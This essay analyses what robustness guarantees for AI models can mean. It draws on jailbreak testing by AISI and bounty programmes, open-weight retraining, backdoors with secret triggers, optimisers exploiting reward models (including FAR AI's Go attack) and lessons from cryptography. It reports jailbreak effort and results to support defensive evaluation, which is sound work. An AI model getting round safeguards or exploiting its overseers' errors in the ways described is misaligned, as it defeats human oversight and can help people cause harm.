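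The number of attempts can also change which of two models is safer. Biroli calculates that if two models have the same average resistance, the one whose resistance varies more across requests fails on more requests in a short attack but fewer in a long one.

Some developers now report results by number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that the model passes at a budget of *n* only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* adaptive attacks. A single refusal rate is harder to interpret. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 26 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success against Astra, and five against Sol. Both numbers would change if some attempts were more likely to succeed than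 others.

### Expert hours

Attacking well-defended commercial systems has mainly required the time of skilled people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests these systems by posing as an attacker. It looks for *universal jailbreaks*, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) defines as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to one model. A universal jailbreak can be a general strategy or a fixed text. AISI found at least one in every system it tested, and the answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

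AISI looked for universal jailbreaks that would get answers about biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one for the first system took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Both times are upper limits on the effort needed, so the true ratio may be higher or lower than 40. If somebody published the second attack, breaking that system might also take 10 minutes.

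A model can be well defended on one subject and poorly on another. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI described a model that took his team about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. AISI found similar gaps between providers. It also found that open-weight models are especially quick to break, because anyone who has the weights can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any separate monitor. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across the models in one public competition, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

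Later results on cybersecurity safeguards were similar. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.6 system card that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the reported attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

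Forkast reports that OpenAI also used more than 700,000 processor-hours, or about 80 years on one processor, to search automatically for jailbreaks. A search of this size can find many attacks for the developer to fix, but it does not imply that the next attacker will need nearly as much computation.

AISI's hours are also not directly comparable with an outsider's. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without some of their guardrails, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately. An outsider with the same skills would probably need longer. But attackers can share the cost of a reusable jailbreak. If an expert charges $200 an hour, a jailbreak that takes seven hours costs $1,400, or $14 each for 100 users. In February 2026, AISI introduced an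 automated method that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems, so automation may reduce the cost further.

### Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, separate models that screen prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. Participants received ten forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten, according to the rules quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none succeeded. According to the security company NeuralTrust, somebody later found a universal jailbreak in a live demonstration of the system.

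If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate per hour, 3,000 hours without success let us be 95% confident that the rate is at most one per 1,000 hours, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to random tests. But this bound applies to the people who took part, who spent about 16 hours each on average. An expert who works on the problem for 200 hours, or who knows something the participants did not, may find a universal jailbreak much sooner than this rate implies.

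The definition of "universal" also limits the result. An attack that got nine of the ten answers would not have counted, though a real attacker may need only one. The test was designed for harmful projects that require many answers, such as making illegal substances at scale. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a second generation of classifiers with eight questions. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight in as much detail as an undefended model would give. The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used a fortieth of the baseline classifier's computation.

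Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had several groups, including AISI and the US government, test its safeguards. They spent thousands of hours and found no universal jailbreak, here meaning a method that bypasses the safeguards very broadly. SC Media reports that a public bounty programme also found none in about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, though it found two jailbreaks for specific tasks. An automated attacker with up to 400 turns succeeded on 5.4% of cybersecurity tasks against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8.

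Within days of the release, an outside hacker claimed to have broken the safeguards. The security expert Bruce Schneier accepted the claim in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), but Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A single forbidden answer would refute a claim of worst-case robustness, but not Anthropic's narrower claim that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

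For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the results of several outside tests:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete, working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it did obtain one with the help of a second, less capable model.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon.
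- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for 2 of 200 queries. Both were dual-use queries, which can have legitimate purposes.

The test covered only 74 hours, so by the 3/*n* rule its result is compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 25 hours of similar work. Anthropic writes that it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust, and it continues to look for jailbreaks to fix.

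Anthropic has also proposed a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks that is partly based on how hard they are to find. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero on the last factor, but gets the full score once it is public.

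## Which definition fits which guarantee

People can reach a failing input by accident, by searching for it, or by knowing it in advance. A guarantee that protects well against one of these can offer almost no protection against another.

### Accidents in ordinary use

If nobody is looking for failures, the operator of a large service mainly needs to know how many of the next billion requests will go wrong. Distributional robustness gives that number directly. Worst-case robustness would also be enough, but nobody can prove it for a chatbot, and a single failing string refutes it, even if no user will ever type that string.

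A bounded-attacker guarantee can be too weak here, even though it sounds stricter than a failure rate. Suppose an attacker with 1,000 queries has at most a 1% chance of finding a failing input. Since the attacker could send 1,000 ordinary requests, the failure rate on ordinary traffic is at most about one in 100,000. That still allows about 10,000 failures over a billion requests.

But the failure rate is an average, so it doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. Suppose a million copies of a model each read one news story a day, and one story in a million makes the model fail. If the copies read different stories, about one copy fails per day. If they all read the same story, they go about 2,700 years on average without a failure, and then every copy fails on the same day. An operator worried about simultaneous failures needs a separate limit on them.

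### Outsiders who misuse a hosted model

People who misuse a hosted model choose their own prompts, so the failure rate on ordinary traffic doesn't limit them. Bounded-attacker robustness fits this case best because the provider keeps the weights private, controls how many queries each account can send, and can change the model after a failure.

The budget in such a guarantee has to cover all attackers together. If 1,000 groups try independently and each has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the probability that at least one succeeds is 99.996%. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so a prompt that works on one copy will usually work on the others. Once somebody publishes it, other attackers only have to paste it. Encryption is different because users have their own keys, so someone who spends a year recovering one key can read only that user's messages.

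Attackers can also share an idea instead of an exact input. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the research organisation FAR AI describes training an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Without further training, that opponent also won about 3% of its games against two other strong programs, which is better than human professionals do. A Go player on the team then adapted the strategy by hand and, after a few games of trial and error, frequently beat one of those programs.

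The provider's main advantage is that it can repair the model. If attackers find a universal jailbreak every 60 days on average and the provider blocks each one within two days, the model is exposed about 3% of the time. Repairs this fast may be good enough against a harmful project that needs weeks of help, but they don't protect against harm that takes only one answer.

### Anyone who holds the weights

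People who download a model can search for failing inputs privately, with no rate limit, and can retrain the model. All three definitions describe the released function. Retraining produces a different function, so even a worst-case proof about the original does not apply to the retrained model.

A developer could extend the bounded-attacker definition by counting changes to the weights as part of the attack. The developer would then guarantee a minimum amount of computation needed to turn the released model into one that does the forbidden task. That minimum can't exceed the computation needed to train a comparable model from scratch, because an attacker can always ignore the released weights. Releasing the weights adds to the danger only to the extent that altering them takes less computation than training from scratch. If altering them takes little computation, as it does when the only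 obstacle is refusal training, the developer has to argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

Nobody can recall a downloaded file, so the guarantee has to last as long as the ability stays dangerous. Encrypted data pose a similar problem. In *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, Sabin (2026) reports a US National Security Agency (NSA) warning that adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later. Stronger encryption introduced next year will not protect those copies.

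A company that downloads a model and offers it unchanged to its own customers is closer to the hosted case. Its customers cannot retrain the copy it runs, but they can download the same weights and prepare attacks on their own computers. The company should therefore count its attackers' computing power as well as their queries.

### A supplier or model with a secret trigger

Making failures hard to find doesn't protect against someone who already has the key to a backdoor. A low failure rate doesn't help either, because the key holder decides when the failure happens. Of the three definitions, only worst-case robustness covers this case.

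A client generally cannot get that assurance by examining the finished model, because some backdoors are undetectable even with the full weights. The client has to rely instead on evidence about how the supplier trained the model. It can also limit the damage from a single triggered failure. For example, a bank could require two models from unconnected suppliers to approve each loan, so that a dishonest supplier would also need the other's key. Records of honest training are less useful if the model developed a trigger that nobody intended, and limits on what the model may do without a second check then matter more.

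### An optimiser that searches for errors in its overseer

Developers often train a model with a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. Training favours answers that get high scores, including those the reward model overrates. Training can therefore find inputs on which the reward model fails, even if nobody intends an attack.

FAR AI argues that most plans for aligning a powerful system depend on helper models of this kind, and that the helpers will be exploitable. In 2023, the organisation knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. It rated the risk of exploitation as high when a learned reward model supplies the training signal, and low to medium when the main system only imitates examples or the helper only audits the finished system.

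FAR AI chose Go for its experiments because it expected programs built to beat opponents to be unusually hard to exploit. Its attacker used less than 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo, yet won 97% of games against a superhuman version. An early form of the attack stopped working once KataGo examined 32 positions before each move. A later form still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play. Giving an overseer more time to think may therefore leave a deep weakness in place.

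Some alignment researchers reply that safety need not always hold up against an adversary. An agent that wants diamonds might have a slightly wrong idea of what a diamond is, so that a certain unusual fake would also satisfy it. It has good reason to study geology, because that has led to diamonds before, but no obvious reason to search for objects that would fool it. People also plan by building on methods that have worked, rather than by hiring someone to write the most convincing plan possible and then following it. On this view, an overseer that is right in ordinary cases may be good enough, because nothing is searching for the cases it gets wrong.

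Defenders of the adversarial standard answer that a planner compares many possible actions and picks the one with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick actions whose value it overestimates. A new environment may also make it easy to produce fakes that were impossible in training. And if developers correct the agent's values whenever it finds a loophole, they may leave its habit of trying odd shortcuts intact. The other side expects the habit to fade because, unlike honest mining, it earns no lasting reward.

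This disagreement mostly concerns how an agent plans once it has roughly the right values. It doesn't help much with a reward model during training because, as FAR AI points out, the optimisation process exploits the model's mistakes whether or not the trained system wants to. FAR AI's case is therefore stronger for reward models than for a finished agent's planning.

The right definition also depends on how much the optimiser searches. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives top marks to one in a million of the original model's answers. If the developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the best, the chance that any of them is such an error is at most 0.1%, so a distributional guarantee is still informative. Full training can favour particular answers much more strongly than this, so the same guarantee may be less informative.

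Developers often penalise a model during training for drifting away from its original behaviour. FAR AI notes that language models need such a penalty because reward models give high scores to gibberish. The usual penalty is on KL divergence, the average logarithm of how many times as likely the new model makes each answer. If no answer can become more than 2¹⁰ times as likely, wrongly rewarded answers make up at most about 0.1% of the total in this example. If only the average is limited to 10 bits, they can make up about 55%, because the model can make them much more than 2¹⁰ times as likely and still stay within the average.

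A developer using a strong optimiser needs bounded-attacker robustness, where the attacker's budget is at least as large as the training run's and includes access to gradients if training uses them. An attacker with a much smaller budget beat KataGo. FAR AI counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit systems to cause catastrophic outcomes, which allows small losses. Even by this low standard, its subjective estimates in 2023 were a 20% chance of a solution before transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale), 45% after it, and 35% never. FAR AI was more interested in alignment methods that still work when the helper is vulnerable.

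### The case for worst-case proof

Some researchers want proofs for the most capable systems. In 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed a programme called "Guaranteed Safe AI", which requires a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out entirely.

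A worst-case proof doesn't depend on what attackers know or can compute, so it still holds if someone finds a better attack, leaks a key or runs an optimiser with more computing power. It therefore covers secret triggers and powerful optimisers, the two cases where bounded-attacker guarantees are weakest.

Critics object that the difficulty moves to building the world model and writing the specification. Nobody has equations for how people respond to advice, or a formal definition of harm that covers everything an assistant might be asked to do. If the world model omits something, a system can satisfy the proof and still cause a disaster, and a strong optimiser may find that omission. The proof also becomes outdated when the world changes.

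Certificates for classifiers have a related limit. A tampered image can also have a certificate, so Cullen and colleagues conclude that users can reliably act only on a missing one.

Proof is more realistic for narrow tasks. FAR AI notes that a program can play noughts and crosses perfectly by examining every line of play, and thinks a poker program with a provable limit on its losses may be feasible. A developer could similarly prove that a small program checking a large model's payment requests never passes on one above a fixed sum, whatever the model outputs. This protects against both secret triggers and clever prompts, but only for harms the small program can detect.

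### The case for bounded attackers

Supporters of the bounded-attacker standard can point to cryptography, which protects banking and communications without worst-case security. FAR AI recounts that for many decades no cipher could withstand serious attack. The Data Encryption Standard appeared in 1975 and was broken in 1999, mainly because its keys were too short. Its successor AES, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense public study. If AI security follows the same course, defenders could eventually gain a lasting advantage.

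Cryptographers gained their confidence through decades of attacks on a few precisely defined problems. Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that such stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. Language models get far less of it, because developers test each version for weeks or months and then replace it, and its weaknesses don't reduce to one mathematical problem that outsiders could study. Results for one version carry over to the next only if the two have similar weaknesses.

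The bounded-attacker standard is a poor basis for a permanent guarantee, but it is still the best standard available for misuse of a hosted model, because a proof isn't feasible and the provider can respond to new attacks.

### Hardness at a given date

An estimate of how hard an attack is depends on the algorithms and tools that people know about when they make it. In factoring, for example, the public record set in February 2020 lasted until Eric Lu factored the challenge number RSA-260 on 3 September 2026 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two factors that he found with Claude on 19 September. The record rose from 829 bits to 862 and then 896 within 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

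AI coding agents helped with both records, but neither needed new mathematics. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes them to faster engineering, mainly moving the best known factoring algorithm to graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the work for RSA-896 at about 30 GPU-years over ten days, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. The six years without a new record before September were therefore poor evidence of how hard these numbers were to factor, and mostly showed that nobody had put in enough effort and published the result.

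#### Assumptions can fail without making attacks cheaper

The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* held that solving certain logic problems with *n* variables takes a number of steps exponential in *n*. OpenAI's model refuted it in October 2026. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

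The refutation does matter for theorems. The short signatures in Garg and colleagues' classifier need a one-way function that takes exponential time to invert. After the refutation, a function whose circuit size grows linearly with *n* no longer qualifies, because inverting it is a logic problem whose number of variables also grows linearly with *n*.

Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that refuting the hypothesis does not establish that P equals NP. According to Quanta Magazine, the P versus NP question was still open in December 2026. It asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. If P equalled NP, one-way functions could not exist. But proving that P and NP differ would not be enough for cryptography, which needs problems that are hard on randomly generated instances and not just on a few.

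Anthropic's results on lattice problems, the basis of several standards meant to resist quantum computers, also show how far an attack's theoretical speed can differ from its practical difficulty. Its new quantum algorithm attacks some structured lattice problems in a number of steps that is roughly *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, far fewer than an exponential number when *n* is large. But the standards keep *n* at 256 and add security by using more components.

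*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, found that the attack requires vastly more computation than older attacks on these standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that the algorithm does not break lattice cryptography. CIRG expects improvements soon, but it is unclear whether they will reduce the computation needed for a practical attack. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run.

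#### AI systems that look for weaknesses

A capable attacker can now use AI for part of the search. TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in a weakened test version of the HAWK signature scheme, which was enough to recover the whole key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The model also devised a theoretical attack on seven of AES-128's ten rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. Neither result threatens systems in use. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind, under human supervision, found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems.

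Outsiders don't always learn when failures become easier to find. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses they disclosed in December, but restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Published estimates of how hard it is to find failures in the affected systems may now be too high, and the public has no way to correct them. The same can happen with a chatbot if an attacker finds a jailbreak and keeps it private.

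CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Such reports would be equally useful for attacks on AI models, because a failed search is informative only if readers know how thorough it was.

### How long a safety margin lasts

A simple calculation shows why a bounded-attacker guarantee needs an expiry date. Suppose that an attack now costs 2ᵏ times as much as the attacker can spend, and that its cost halves every *T* months. After *t* months, the remaining margin is

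2^(*k* − *t*/*T*),

which reaches 1 when *t* = *kT*. The margin lasts *kT* months.

| Margin today | Cost halves every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) | 8.75 years | 17.5 years | 35 years |

The last row is close to the estimate in *Is RSA broken?* that RSA-2048 is 35 billion times harder to factor than the current record. All the durations are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody knows whether attacks get easier at a steady rate.

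Attackers may also gain resources. If their budget doubles every *S* months while the attack cost halves every *T* months, the margin lasts *k*/(1/*T* + 1/*S*) months. With *k* = 10 and both periods equal to six months, the margin lasts 30 months, instead of the 60 it would last if the budget stayed fixed.

Sudden discoveries are harder to plan for. A speed-up of 200 to 800 times, like the one for seven-round AES, removes about 8 to 10 bits of margin. A model with a 10-bit margin could lose nearly all of it in a day, whatever the value of *T*.

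Cryptographers respond by making schemes replaceable. According to Otto, the NSA's December advisory treats replaceability as being as important as strength. An executive order earlier in the year moved the federal deadline for adopting quantum-resistant cryptography from 2035 to 2030. CIRG also recommends hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that one discovery is less likely to break both. An AI developer can put several safeguards in series for the same reason, but safeguards trained on similar data may share weaknesses. A provider who can replace a hosted model within days can accept a smaller safety margin than one who has published the weights.

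### What a complete guarantee has to state

A guarantee about attackers needs six parts. For a hosted assistant, they might look like this:

- **Failure.** The assistant gives detailed answers to all ten questions on a fixed list of forbidden requests, in the opinion of named judges. Harms that need only one answer require a separate guarantee.
- **Access.** Attackers see only the assistant's replies. They don't have the weights, the safeguards' internal scores or the key to a planted trigger.
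- **Budget.** All attackers who might share results have 1,000 expert hours between them, along with stated limits on queries and computing power. The limits include any work that AI agents do for them.
- **Success probability.** The chance that anyone finds a universal jailbreak within this budget is at most 5%.
- **Assumptions.** The weights stay secret, the training process was honest, and the testers were about as skilled and well equipped as real attackers.
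- **Expiry date.** The guarantee ends after six months, or earlier if the weights leak, the model changes or somebody publishes a jailbreak.

Testing alone could hardly support these numbers. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate per hour, a 5% limit over 1,000 hours requires a rate below about one per 19,500 hours. To be 95% confident of that, the developer would need about 58,000 hours of testing without a success. The 3,000 hours of human testing on Anthropic's 2025 prototype support the same 5% limit only for a total budget of about 51 hours. If attackers became twice as efficient every six months, that budget would fall to about 26 hours by the expiry date.
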